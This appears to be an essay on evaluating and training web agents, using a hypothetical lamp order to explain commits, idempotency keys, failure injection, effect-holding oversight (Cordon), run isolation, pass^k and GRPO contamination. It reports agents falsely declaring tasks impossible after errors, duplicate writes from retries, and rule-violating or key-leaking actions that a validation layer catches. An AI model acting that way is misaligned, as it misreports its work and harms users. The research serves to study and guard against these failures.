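An agent with the right account can order the lamp, but clicking the order button does not by itself create an order. The order exists once the shop's server commits it, meaning that the server has saved it in a way that would survive a crash. Several machines must process the request first, and the page may show a success message before the commit, after it or not at all.

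### The stages of the lamp order

| Stage | What the page may show | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The browser passes the click to the order button | a pressed button | a cookie banner takes the click, or the button's script has not loaded |
| The page's script checks the form and builds a request | a spinning wheel, or already "Thank you" | the script finds a missing postcode and sends nothing |
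| The request leaves the browser | no change | the connection breaks on the way |
| The server receives the request | no change | the session has expired, or another customer has just bought the lamp |
| The server acknowledges the request | "We have received your order" | the program that handles the order later rejects it |
| The server commits the order | a confirmation with an order number, once the reply arrives | the reply gets lost |
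| Later work follows: stock, payment, email | a new status in the order history | the bank declines the payment, or the email bounces |

A shop can acknowledge an order before or after committing it. A simple shop commits the order and then replies, so a customer who sees the confirmation page has an order. A busy shop may put the request in a queue, reply immediately and commit the order a few seconds later.

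The later work involves further commits, some of them on the machines of the payment company and the customer's mail provider. The payment company often reserves the money when the customer orders and takes it, a step called capture, when the shop ships the lamp. The order can therefore exist for days before any money moves, and the capture can still fail if the card expires in the meantime. Because these commits happen at different times, the task "order the lamp" ends at an earlier commit than the task "order and pay for the lamp".

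### Pages that run ahead of the server

Many pages show success before the server has replied, because this makes them feel faster. When a customer clicks "Add to cart", the script immediately changes the cart's counter from 0 to 1 and sends the request in the background. If the server refuses, the script should change the counter back, but its programmer may have forgotten this case, or the agent may already have moved on. The browser may also cancel the request before it reaches the shop if the agent reads the counter and declares the task complete, and the evaluator then closes the browser. Waiting for network activity to stop before closing the browser makes this less likely.

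A server can also report that it has accepted a request but not finished processing it. Every HTTP response carries a status code, and *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding et al., 2022), the standard RFC 9110, defines code 202, "Accepted", for this case. The server may still reject the request when it processes it. Mlytics' *HTTP request methods* gives the example of a deletion that the server has queued. HTTP has no way to send a second status code for the same request later, so the page has to send a new request to check the result or learn it some other way.

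The agent rarely sees the HTTP status code. A shop can show the same green tick for 202, which means the request was accepted but may not be finished, as for 200, the ordinary code for success. Even a scorer that reads the code from the network trace will count unfinished orders as completed if it treats every code from 200 to 299 as a completed order.

Even after the commit, the shop may briefly show old data. Large sites spread queries across several copies of their database, called replicas. One machine, the primary, accepts changes and passes them on to the replicas, which may lag behind it by a fraction of a second or, under heavy load, much longer. If the agent orders the lamp and immediately opens the order history, a replica may return an empty list, and the agent may conclude that the order failed. The same delay can affect a reset, because a replica may still show run A's order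 to run B after the primary has returned to the initial data.

### Safe and idempotent requests

Whether an agent can repeat a request without harm depends on what the request does. Every HTTP request names a method, such as GET or POST. Fielding et al. define a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so the client neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. They define a method as idempotent if making the same request several times has the same intended effect as making it once. All safe methods are idempotent. The table applies the summary in Infusionsoft's *HTTP Methods* to the lamp shop.

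| Method | Safe | Idempotent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | yes | yes | open the lamp's page |
| PUT | no | yes | replace the delivery address with a new one |
| DELETE | no | yes | remove a saved address |
| POST | no | not in general | place an order |

The definition of idempotence covers only a request's intended effect. Two GET requests may add two log entries, and a second DELETE may return "not found" where the first returned success. Both methods are still idempotent because repeating the request leaves the resource in the same state.

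These properties are conventions that a site can break. A server can attach a non-idempotent operation to a method that should be idempotent, according to MDN, a reference work for web programmers. For example, a shop could place an order whenever a browser opens a certain link, even though opening a link sends a GET request. Conversely, many sites use POST for searches that change nothing. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026) proposes a new method for such searches that would let a client repeat them without worrying about partial changes.

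A broken convention matters because software can repeat requests without any action by the agent. In a 2025 discussion of a proposed retry feature for browsers, Amni quotes a comment that Safari already retries safe requests automatically in some situations. If the shop places orders through GET, such a retry could buy a second lamp after a single click. Nottingham explains in a draft that an earlier version of the HTTP standard forbade browsers to retry requests automatically when the method was not idempotent, unless they could tell that repetition was harmless. Nottingham also found that some clients did not follow the rules consistently. On GitHub, the user F7502 reports that Resty, a library for sending HTTP requests, automatically repeated a POST request and caused problems in the user's system. An experimenter who uses such a library between the agent and the shop may therefore find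 duplicate orders caused by the library rather than the agent.

### When no reply arrives

Suppose the agent clicks the order button and the browser reports a timeout after 30 seconds. The request may never have reached the shop, the server may have failed before committing the order, or the server may have committed the order but its reply may have been lost. The browser reports the same timeout in all three cases. This uncertainty also makes it risky to repeat an interrupted action after a crash, so *Belayer* returns to a checkpoint instead.

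An agent cannot tell from a timeout alone whether the shop committed its order. Suppose that 2% of order requests never reach the shop, and that 2% of the orders it commits lose their reply. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 requests never arrive. The other 9,800 become orders, of which 196 lose their reply. The agents see 396 identical timeouts, and the order exists in 196 of them, or 49.5%. An agent that always made the same assumption after a timeout, whether success or failure, would be wrong about half the time.

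#### The two generals

This situation resembles the two generals problem from distributed computing. Two generals can defeat a city only if they attack together, and they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. They want a procedure that meets three conditions: they always make the same decision, whichever messages are lost; they attack if every message arrives; and a general who receives no messages stays in camp.

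No procedure with a limited number of messages has all three properties. Suppose every message arrives and both generals attack. If the enemy had captured the last messenger, the general who sent that message would have noticed no difference and still attacked. The other general would have attacked too, because they always decide alike. Repeating this argument for each earlier message shows that both would attack even if no message arrived. One of them would then attack having heard nothing, which contradicts the third property.

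For the lamp order, this means that if the network can lose messages, no exchange between browser and shop can guarantee that, by a fixed deadline, the browser records the order as committed if and only if the shop has committed it. Adding more confirmations does not help, because the last one can also be lost.

Reliable shopping is still possible despite this result, because a purchase requires less than a joint attack. The shop can safely commit an order without knowing whether the customer has seen the confirmation. It can also ensure that repeated requests create only one order by keeping a record of what it has done. If the network eventually lets messages through, a browser that keeps retrying will eventually get an answer. Agreement by a deadline can be very likely, though not certain. If each exchange fails independently with a probability of 2%, three attempts all fail in only 8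 cases out of a million.

### Twenty duplicate orders

The danger lies in repeating a request that the shop treats as new. As a hypothetical example, suppose an agent attempts the order task 1,000 times, each time in a fresh copy of a shop with plenty of lamps in stock. The shop commits every order, but 2% of the replies get lost. The agent always retries once after a timeout, and every retry also succeeds. The expected number of duplicate orders is

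1,000 × 0.02 = 20

and chance would usually keep the actual number between 11 and 29.

A scorer that only checks for an order would pass all 1,000 runs, while one that compares the whole database would pass about 980. If only one lamp were in stock, the retry would instead fail because the lamp had sold out, and the agent might report that it could not buy a lamp it had just bought.

An agent that never retries creates no duplicates, but it fails whenever the request itself gets lost. The shop can remove this dilemma with an idempotency key, a unique code by which it recognises a repeated request:

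1. When the checkout page opens, its script generates a long random key, K.
2. The browser sends the order together with K.
3. The server stores K, the order and its intended reply in a single database transaction, so that it keeps either all three or none.
4. The reply gets lost, and the browser reports a timeout.
5. The browser sends the same order again, with the same key.
6. The server finds K in its records, creates no new order and sends the stored reply again.

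If the first request never arrived, the server doesn't find K at step 6 and places the order normally. The browser can therefore retry the same way after every timeout without knowing what went wrong. Step 3 must store the order and the key in a single transaction, because a server that stored the order and crashed before storing the key would accept the retry as a second order. The database must also prevent two rows from having the same key, in case both requests arrive at almost the same moment.

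In the example, the 20 retries would return the original order numbers, and the shop would have 1,000 orders instead of 1,020. But the key covers only the operation for which the server checks it. The shop needs another key when it asks the payment company to charge the card, because that reply can get lost too and a retry could charge the card twice. Keys also expire. If the shop deletes them after a day, an agent that resumes a paused run after two days and repeats its request will buy another lamp.

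The browser must also send the same key when it retries a request. If the page's script generates a new key whenever the page loads, an agent that refreshes the page and clicks again sends a different key, which no longer identifies the request as a duplicate. Some sites don't use keys, and an agent can't add one itself because the server would ignore it.

Keys are server state, so a reset has to remove them too. Suppose a reset deletes run A's order but leaves its key, and a fixed random seed makes the page generate the same key in run B. The server then sends run A's stored confirmation to run B's agent and creates no order.

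### Checking the order history first

An agent that sees a timeout could check the order history before trying again, and stop if the order is there. This takes a few extra steps, but it works on sites without idempotency keys and is what a careful person would do.

An empty history is weaker evidence. The request may still be in a queue, or a replica may not have received the order yet. If the agent checks after two seconds, finds nothing and orders again, while the shop commits the first request after three seconds, the customer gets two lamps. Checking first is therefore reliable only under certain conditions:

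- The first request has either committed or can no longer do so. The agent has to wait longer than the shop ever takes to process an order, and a shop rarely publishes that limit.
- The history is up to date, either because the primary answers or because the agent has waited for the replicas.
- The agent can recognise the order. If the customer bought the same lamp last week, one lamp in the list proves nothing unless the agent noted the list beforehand or can compare times.
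- Nobody else is ordering from the same account.

The idempotency key avoids these conditions because the shop checks for the key and creates the order in one step. When the agent checks the history and then orders, an earlier request can commit between the two steps. Without a key, the agent can wait, check again and, for an expensive purchase, ask the user before retrying.

### Testing agents with broken connections

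*WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) adds failures to existing benchmarks without changing the agent or the website. Its proxy, a program that relays all traffic between the browser and the servers, decrypts each message, changes it if a rule applies, and encrypts it again. A rule can apply to a particular address and, for example, only to every third visit to it.

Kara and colleagues tested three kinds of failure. For a network error, the proxy waits ten seconds and shows an error page. For a server error, it returns status code 500, the code for an unspecified server fault. For the third kind, it delays the page's scripts by ten seconds, so that buttons appear but don't work. In another condition, the agent's instructions told it to refresh the page after a temporary error. The table shows success rates in percent for one agent on each benchmark, all using GPT-4o. The REAL benchmark consists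 of copies of well-known commercial sites.

| Benchmark | Tasks | No failure | Network error | Network error, told to refresh | Server error | Server error, told to refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 660 | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 112 | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

On WebArena, network errors reduced the success rate by 70% in relative terms, mainly because the agent gave up, often reporting that the task was impossible. It took 3.2 steps on average instead of 12.6. WebVoyager's agent coped better with server errors because its software sends it to Google when a page fails, and it can continue from there.

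The instruction to refresh almost removed the losses on WebVoyager but had little effect on REAL, where the change from 4.5% to 3.6% under network errors is a single task. The gain for server errors on WebVoyager is 0.25% in the paper's text, but its table has a rise from 30% to 41%. Slow scripts raised the success rate on WebVoyager's live sites by 2% but were more disruptive on the other two benchmarks, whose pages load fewer scripts. GPT-4o is now an old model, so later agents may recover more often.

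Refreshing is good advice when the agent is only reading a page. It can be harmful after an order, because if the page came from a POST request, the browser offers to send the form again. Kara and colleagues measure success, time and the amount of text the model processes, but they do not count duplicate writes, so their results show whether agents persist after a failure but not whether they do so safely.

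An evaluator could use the same proxy to test this by letting the order request reach the shop, replacing the shop's reply with an error and then counting the orders in the database. The database would hold one order if the agent checked the order history, but might hold two if the agent clicked again without checking.

ClawEnvKit's mock services include such failures in every task. They disturb 25% of POST requests. Of these, 35% return code 429 ("too many requests"), 35% return code 500, and 30% succeed after a delay of two to four seconds. Nearly every operation can be disturbed, because the generator uses POST even for reading a list of tasks. The agent therefore cannot tell from the request method whether a retry is harmless.

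Li and colleagues give 20% of the score to robustness, the fraction of injected errors from which the agent recovered. An agent recovers if it successfully repeats the same action within the next five entries in the server's log. This rewards a prompt retry, which is appropriate if the service did nothing before returning the error. If the service had already sent an email, the same rule would reward the agent for sending it twice. A task's author could prevent this by checking for an exact number of calls, which the scorer supports, but the most common kind of check requires only that the call happened at least once.

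The robustness part also has not yet separated good agents from bad ones, since all eight models and all the agent programs in the main results scored 100% on it. The errors don't come from a fixed random seed, so they can differ between two runs of the same task. An experimenter who wants to compare runs should record the seed, or the complete schedule of failures, as part of the initial state.

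### Holding effects back until the task passes a check

Instead of dealing with an unwanted order afterwards, the software around the agent can delay the order until it has seen the rest of the task. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that does this for agents that work through tools, such as a command line or a messaging service. It treats the whole task as one transaction, in three phases:

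1. Prepare: the system applies changes to local files in a private copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. Actions that would affect the outside world, such as sending a message, go into a waiting list called the effect outbox.
2. Validate: it checks all the changes and waiting actions together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the system's rules. It also tracks which results went into which actions.
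3. Commit or abort: if the check passes, it copies the files into place and releases the waiting actions. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the steps together can reveal problems that no single step shows. In Chen and colleagues' example, an agent investigating a fault reads a log that contains a secret access key, summarises the log and prepares a message to coworkers that includes the summary. Each step looks normal, but together they could leak the key. In the lamp shop, checking the outbox could reveal two identical orders, or the cancellation of the customer's bookcase, before either reached the shop.

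Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks in which an agent would break a rule. Without protection, the forbidden effect happened in all 45. Defences modelled on existing methods, such as approving each tool call or filtering outgoing text, stopped 14, detected another 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Chen and colleagues' own system, Cordon, stopped all 45, but they built the tasks around the kinds of violation it checks for, which makes the perfect score less impressive. On harmless tasks from two benchmarks, Cordon hardly changed success rates: 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% with and without it on Terminal-Bench. When an approver accepted every risky action, the average time for the 45 tasks rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

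A browser is harder to control in this way. Cordon relies on each tool to declare what it reads, changes and sends, and blocks undeclared operations or records them as violations. A click comes with no such declaration, and the same action may open a menu or place an order. A version for web agents would have to intercept the browser's requests, as the WAREX proxy does, and identify which of the shop's server routes have lasting effects. It would also have to show the agent something while the order was on hold, because the real confirmation page, with its order number, does not exist until the shop receives the request. The lamp may sell out in the meantime.

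Even with the outbox, a reply can be lost when Cordon releases the order. Each waiting action has an idempotency key, and Cordon stores one response for each combination of its own operation and key, so repeating a command to Cordon does no harm. But an outside shop may not support such keys. If Cordon crashes after sending an action, it resends the action only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it records what it knows and leaves the order for someone to check or, where possible, compensate for.

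## When a result is final and when two runs are separate

While someone still has to check whether an order exists, the run that placed it has no settled result, but the evaluator has to record a score. Evaluators usually score the state they find at the endpoint, the moment when they stop asking the agent for actions, and count each run as one trial. Casheekar and Tangirala, in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, point out that this practice relies on two conditions, neither of which follows from the agent having stopped:

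- Outcome finality means that no later event can change the recorded result.
- Separation between runs means that one run cannot change another run's relevant starting conditions or outcome.

Suppose the lamp shop puts orders in a queue and commits each one three seconds later. The agent in run A clicks the order button, sees "We have received your order" and stops. Run B then attempts the same task from a different customer account. The evaluator can score run A at once or wait until the order is committed, and can use one shop for both runs or give each run its own.

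| Scoring and isolation | Run A's result | What run B finds |
|---|---|---|
| Score at once, one shop | open, because the shop may still reject the order | no lamp, once the order commits |
| Wait for the order, one shop | final | no lamp |
| Score at once, two shops | open | a lamp |
| Wait for the order, two shops | final | a lamp |

In the second row, waiting makes the result of run A's order final, but the runs are not separate because the stock is still at zero. In the third row, a second shop keeps run B separate, but run A's result is not final because it is still unclear whether the first shop accepted the order.

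### What the score claims

Whether a result is final depends on what the score is meant to show. "The shop acknowledged the order" is final at the endpoint. "The shop committed the order within 24 hours" is final once the order commits, or after 24 hours without a commit. The second statement remains true even if the customer cancels the next week. Later changes at the shop matter only if they could alter the stated outcome.

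A limit on the number of actions needs the same precision. If the task is to buy the lamp within 30 actions, the limit is part of the task. If the evaluator stops at 30 actions only to save time, an order placed by the last action may still commit after the run stops, and a score taken immediately would miss it.

The choice of when to score can change which agent appears better. Suppose agent X gets 90 of 100 orders acknowledged, but the shop later rejects 20 of those 90 because of incomplete addresses. Agent Y gets 80 acknowledged, and all 80 commit. Agent X leads 90 to 80 at the endpoint but trails 70 to 80 once the orders settle.

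An evaluator can sometimes declare a result final before everything has finished. Suppose the task limits the total price to $30, the lamp costs $25, and the shop has not yet set the delivery charge. If the shop's rules allow only charges between $2 and $4, the total will be within the limit. If delivery can cost up to $8, the evaluator has to wait or report the result as unresolved.

### A replay with fixed actions

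Casheekar and Tangirala tested both conditions without a language model. A program replayed the same tool calls every time, so any difference in the results had to come from the evaluation policy. One call asked a small service on the same computer to store a value. The service acknowledged the request, then stored the value after a set delay of 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds. Five schedules, four delays and ten repetitions gave 200 trials for each policy.

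The experiment compared three ways of scoring. Snapshot scoring read the stored value at the endpoint. Reconciliation waited until the write had succeeded, failed or been cancelled. Verified cancellation cancelled any pending write, confirmed that it could no longer happen, and then scored.

| Scoring policy | Successes with no delay | Successes with a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
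| Reconciliation | 50 of 50 | 150 of 150 |
| Verified cancellation | 50 of 50 | 0 of 150 |

Snapshots and verified cancellation gave the same numbers for different reasons. The snapshots recorded failures for writes that succeeded a fraction of a second later. The failures after cancellation were final, but the evaluator caused them by cancelling the writes. For example, cancelling a pending lamp order would fail an agent that had done everything right. When the service finished each write before replying, scores at the endpoint matched the final results in all 600 trials.

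The program tested whether runs were separate by replaying them in pairs. Run A requested a write, and then run B stored its own starting value in the service. Run B passed if that value was still there when the evaluator scored the run.

| Arrangement | Pairs in which run A changed run B's score |
|---|---|
| Shared state | 150 of 200 |
| Shared state, but run B goes first | 0 of 200 |
| Shared state, but run A writes nothing | 0 of 200 |
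| Separate namespaces (each run's value has its own key) | 0 of 200 |
| Verified reset before run B | 0 of 200 |

Casheekar and Tangirala set the delays themselves, so these counts do not estimate how often the problem occurs on real websites. Run A changed run B at every nonzero delay, and three of the four delays were nonzero, which gives 75%. With nine nonzero delays out of ten, the figure would presumably have been 90%. The repetitions confirm that the timing worked as planned. The experiment is good evidence that scoring and isolation policies alone can change results, but it does not show how much they have changed published results.

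### Why a reset must wait for pending work

In the replay, run B first stores its starting value, which is a simple reset. When there was no delay, the reset replaced run A's write, which had already happened. With a delay, run A's write came after the reset and replaced it.

A leftover stock job can undo a reset of the lamp shop in the same way, even if a check right after the reset shows a stock of one. A verified reset therefore waits until all of run A's operations have ended, restores the initial values, and then checks them. In CUA-Sandbox, the drain step does the waiting.

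The evaluator can cancel the old job instead, but needs the shop to confirm that the job can no longer run, because a cancellation request may arrive after the job has started. Even if run B gets a new shop, the evaluator still has to wait for the old job before giving run A a final score.

### What ten benchmarks document

Casheekar and Tangirala also read the public papers and documentation of ten evaluation protocols to see whether a reader could judge either condition from them. The ten were WebArena, WorkArena, OSWorld, τ-bench and six others that mostly test programming, office work or cybersecurity. They counted a rule as explicit only if a source stated both the rule and what it covered.

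| What the documentation covers | Explicit | Partial | Not reported | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, or deliberate retention of state | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Work still unfinished at the endpoint | 0 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Evidence for counting runs separately | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

WebArena, WorkArena and OSWorld explain their resets, but none reports what happens to unfinished work before scoring. This problem does not arise in τ-bench, because its simulated database changes through ordinary function calls that finish before they return. The evidence that runs are separate is only partial for WebArena, WorkArena and OSWorld. WebArena's sources do not cover state outside its own sites, and OSWorld's do not cover services outside the virtual machine. WorkArena describes its clean-up but no check that the clean-up succeeded.

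Casheekar and Tangirala chose the ten protocols in their review deliberately, so the counts don't represent agent benchmarks in general. Only one person assigned the codes, and nobody repeated the coding independently. A protocol may also have safeguards that its public documents don't mention.

An explicit reset rule may also be too weak for some uses. WebArena's rule counts as explicit, but BrowserGym resets the sites only once per agent. Documentation should therefore state when a reset happens as well as what it restores.

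### A record of unfinished effects

An ordinary log shows that the agent clicked the order button, but may not show what became of the order. Casheekar and Tangirala propose an additional log, the open-effects record, with an entry for every operation or resource that may still matter after the endpoint. The evaluator creates the entry when the action starts the operation and updates it until the matter is settled. For the queued lamp order, a completed entry could look like this:

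| Field | Entry for the lamp order |
|---|---|
| Run and task | run A, "order the desk lamp" |
| Initiating event | action 9 at 10:02:14, a click on "Place order" for one lamp |
| Resource and controller | an order job, which the shop's order program controls |
| Observation handle | job number 5519 |
| Effect status | pending at the endpoint (10:02:15), succeeded by 10:02:19 |
| Possible transitions | before 10:02:19: commit or rejection; afterwards: none that changes whether the order committed |
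| Cross-run scope | the lamp's stock, which run B also uses |
| Verification | a database query at 10:02:19 found the order and a stock of zero |
| Analysis disposition | score of 1 is final; run B waits until a reset has restored the stock and a query has confirmed it |

The observation handle lets the evaluator query the shop about the job instead of relying on the agent's report. The possible transitions show whether the score can still change, and the cross-run scope shows whether another run could be affected. The charge and the confirmation email need their own entries because they can succeed or fail independently of the order.

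If run B had started at 10:02:16, the last field would be different. The evaluator would have to analyse the two runs together, and should not mark the stock as restored just because the analysis accounted for the connection between them.

Software around the agent can fill in much of the record automatically, and the agent can report further effects. But an empty record doesn't prove that nothing is pending, because the software may have missed an operation. Casheekar and Tangirala illustrate the record with an entry from their own replay. They have not yet shown how much work keeping such a record would take on a large benchmark.

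### Repeated trials that are not independent

A single success does not show that an agent is reliable, so some benchmarks repeat each task. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent trials of a task under the same conditions, averaged over tasks. If *c* of a task's *n* trials succeed, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

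where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. If each trial succeeds independently with probability *p*, the true value is *p*ᵏ, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) sets out. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

If the trials affect one another, the formula's result no longer has this meaning and can be much too high. Suppose an agent orders the lamp correctly half the time, and the evaluator runs four trials in sequence from the same account without resetting the shop. The scorer checks for any lamp order from that account, so after the first success every later trial passes too. The probability that all four trials pass is therefore the probability that the first one succeeds, which is 50%. With a separate shop for each trial, it would be 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

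Shared state can also make the estimate too low. If a perfect agent makes eight attempts, from eight accounts, to buy a lamp from a shop with only one in stock, only one attempt succeeds. The estimate is 12.5% for pass^1 and zero for pass^2, although both would be 100% if each attempt had its own shop. Repeating the whole test gives the same wrong estimates, because exactly one attempt succeeds every time.

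Running more trials does not make them independent. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business workflows, runs each of 507 tasks 20 times and treats a task's trials as independent. It also counts system errors as failures. If one outage stopped five trials of the same task, the estimate would count five separate pieces of evidence about the agent, even though the failures had a single cause.

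Separate runs can still have similar results. An agent that cannot use a certain checkout page will fail many shopping tasks, even if each task has its own shop. A better reset would not remove this similarity, because no run has changed another. The similarity matters when an evaluator generalises from a benchmark's tasks to other tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats tasks as independent draws from a larger population, but notes that this is an assumption and that related tasks may need a different model.

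### Eight training runs and one lamp

In training, a connection between runs can change what the model learns. Suppose GRPO starts eight runs of the lamp task at the same time. Each has its own browser and customer account, but they all use the same shop, which has one lamp in stock. All eight agents open the product page while the lamp is still available, add it to the cart and click the order button. The shop accepts the first order and refuses the other seven. The scorer checks for an order from each run's own account, so one run earns 1 and seven earn 0.

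The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125, and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875), or about 0.331. Ignoring the tiny constant δ, the advantages are

- successful run: (1 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ +2.65
- each refused run: (0 − 0.125) / 0.331 ≈ −0.38

With eight separate shops, every run would earn 1. Every advantage would therefore be zero, and the update would correctly favor no run over another.

The eight advantages in the shared shop sum to zero, so their effects on the update would cancel out if the model had written the same text in every run. But a model in training writes different text in different runs. Suppose seven agents check the delivery address before ordering, and the eighth skips the check, so it reaches the shop first. The update then makes skipping the check more likely and checking less likely, even though the check was sensible and did not affect whether the shop had a lamp.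 If the seven agents then truthfully report that the lamp has sold out, the update discourages that report too.

The successful run's advantage grows with the size of the group. When *G* runs compete for one lamp, the successful run has an advantage of √(G − 1) and each of the others has −1/√(G − 1). With 16 runs, the successful run's advantage is about +3.87.

Discarding groups with identical rewards, a common way to save computation, can increase the damage from interference between runs. The model learns nothing from these groups, so Lu and colleagues keep only groups whose rewards differ. This is sensible when each run has its own shop, as theirs do. In a shared shop, the filter would keep the lamp group because its runs had interfered with one another. If 60 of 100 groups have identical rewards and four of the other 40 differ only because of shared stock, those four are 4% of all groups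 but 10% of the groups used in the update.

Some training systems remove runs that failed through no fault of the model. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) argues that the runs in a group need the same kind of opportunity to succeed, and excludes those that never had a valid chance. *Explore More, Drift Less* drops runs with server faults before calculating the group's mean and standard deviation. Dropping the seven refused runs this way would leave only the successful one, with an advantage of zero.

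But this filter would probably miss the seven refused runs, because it detects crashes and similar faults, and a "sold out" page is a correct response from a working server. To identify the cause, the software would need a record that another training run had bought the lamp. *Explore More, Drift Less* also acknowledges that a fault caused by the model may be wrongly attributed to the server, in which case the filter removes a genuine failure and inflates the remaining group's success rate.

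### Contamination in WebArena training

In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) use GRPO to train a model that warns a separate web agent when its next action may lead to trouble. They write that in WebArena's official set-up, all tasks on a site share one container, so a change such as a new code submission on GitLab remains visible to later tasks. They add that running a GRPO group's attempts at the same time in one container would "cause cross contamination".

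Resetting the official containers takes minutes, which is too slow for their training, so they followed WebServ and gave runs isolated containers for the shopping, shop-management, GitLab and Reddit sites. They kept the official version of the map site because its tasks don't change anything.

Isolating runs also caused problems. Wang, Ding and colleagues report frequent timeouts when many runs requested websites at once, and much time lost to retries when launching containers. Training on WebArena cost about twice as much as on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, so on WebArena they trained only their own method with GRPO and compared it with alternatives that had not been trained this way. The comparison on ScienceWorld is fairer because they also trained several of the alternatives with GRPO.

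Other teams take the same view of shared servers. Savadikar and colleagues give each concurrent run its own browser session to keep cookies apart, and its own website container because some tasks change the site. Lu and colleagues criticise an earlier system, WebAgent-R1, for letting several agents use one server, which they say can make training unstable, but they do not measure the effect. The WebAgent-R1 model they cite reached 51.8% on their selection of WebArena tasks, compared with 8.9%, 5.7% and 10.0% on the three sites before training, so sharing a server evidently does not always prevent learning. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Wang, Ding and colleagues trained the same model with and without isolation, so the size of the effect on WebArena is unknown.

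Runs can also be connected through services outside the test environment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes one of the institute's cybersecurity tests, in which later agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online.

### When runs should share state

For some evaluations, there are good reasons to keep state from one run to the next. A real shopping assistant works with an account that contains old orders, saved addresses and perhaps a return in progress. Tests that always start with an empty account can't show whether the assistant can find last month's lamp order or avoid buying the same lamp twice. Some mistakes also become serious only when their effects accumulate, such as a wrong default address that affects every later delivery.

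When a task is meant to span several sessions, persistent state is part of the task, and the evaluator should declare which state persists and when it resets. According to Casheekar and Tangirala, the security benchmark AgentCanary keeps state between the sessions of such a task and resets it after the task ends. Later sessions therefore depend on earlier ones by design, while different tasks remain separate.

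The unit of analysis should then be the whole series of sessions. If an evaluator simulates 20 customers, each with a fresh shop and ten successive sessions, the 200 sessions form 20 independent series. The evaluator can report how many customers had all their requests completed, or give each customer an average score and calculate the uncertainty from those 20 averages.

A statistical model can keep the individual sessions if it allows for the connection between them. In the simplest case, every pair of sessions in a series has the same correlation ρ. For series of *m* sessions, the variance of the average score is then larger than for independent sessions by the factor

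1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten sessions and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The 200 sessions then provide about as much information about the average as 54 independent ones. Treating them as 200 independent trials would make the margin of error look about half as large as it is. Neighbouring sessions may be more closely related than distant ones, in which case a more detailed model is needed.

If GRPO training compares series of sessions, each series in a group should start from the same initial state in its own shop, and the algorithm should compare complete series rather than individual sessions. The fifth session of one series may start with a correct address and the fifth session of another with a wrong one, so comparing their rewards would partly measure what happened in earlier sessions.

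Grouping runs that affected each other can correct the stated uncertainty, but it cannot repair a comparison that those effects have already spoiled. In the replay, treating each pair of runs as one unit reduced 400 rows of data to 200, but run A still changed run B in 150 of the pairs. Similarly, an evaluator could count the eight buyers who tried to order the single lamp as one group and correctly report that one in eight got it. That result describes how buyers fare when they compete for scarce stock. To learn whether the agent can order a lamp, the evaluator would have to rerun the test with a lamp for each buyer.

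## Training and testing on websites that cannot be reset

An evaluator who runs the lamp shop can make sure a lamp is in stock for every buyer. On a public shopping site, only the owner can do that, because the owner controls the server state. But a public site has real layouts, logins and defences against automated visitors, which a shop built for an experiment may lack. Researchers can let agents practise on public sites or on copies that they can reset.

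### The case for live websites

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) argues that real websites are too varied and change too often for a small or artificial set of tasks to teach an agent robust behaviour. Its collection has 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 live websites, although 20 of these sites account for about half the tasks. After training on this collection, an eight-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 test tasks, each from a different website that was absent from training.

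*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used far fewer tasks. It first trained a four-billion-parameter model to imitate 412 successful runs of a larger model, then applied reinforcement learning (GRPO) to about 2,200 tasks on live sites. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, the model's success rate was 32.0% at the start, 47.0% after imitation and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. Comparing these three scores is more reliable than comparing the model with its competitors, because most of the competitors' scores come from earlier papers and reflect the websites as they were then.

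Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ClawBench* that earlier benchmarks on live sites mostly test whether agents can look up information. Their own benchmark tests whether agents can buy things, book appointments and apply for jobs. They argue that an agent for everyday use has to cope with logins, form checks and anti-bot systems, which sandboxes largely leave out.

These defences also interfere with measurement. Yang and colleagues inspected 100 failed runs on Online-Mind2Web and attributed 51 to problems with access or the environment, such as pages that did not load and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. Those runs did not use the paid, CAPTCHA-solving browser service that the official scores depend on. Both training systems also record which websites refuse access and avoid them later. Training therefore tends to shift toward sites with weaker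 defences, which loses some of the realism that live sites were meant to provide.

Live benchmarks also go out of date. WebVoyager originally had 643 tasks. Yang and colleagues used a later version with 595, after other researchers had removed infeasible tasks and updated old information.

### The case for replicas

*Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (Chae, Park and Ritter, 2026) says that real websites are unsafe to explore, are hard to reset and rarely provide feedback that a program can verify. An agent's actions may disturb other users or break a site's rules. On a replica, its actions affect nobody else, and a scorer can query the database instead of using a language model to judge whether the run looks successful. CUA-Gym's mock websites, which start with injected data, serve the same purpose.

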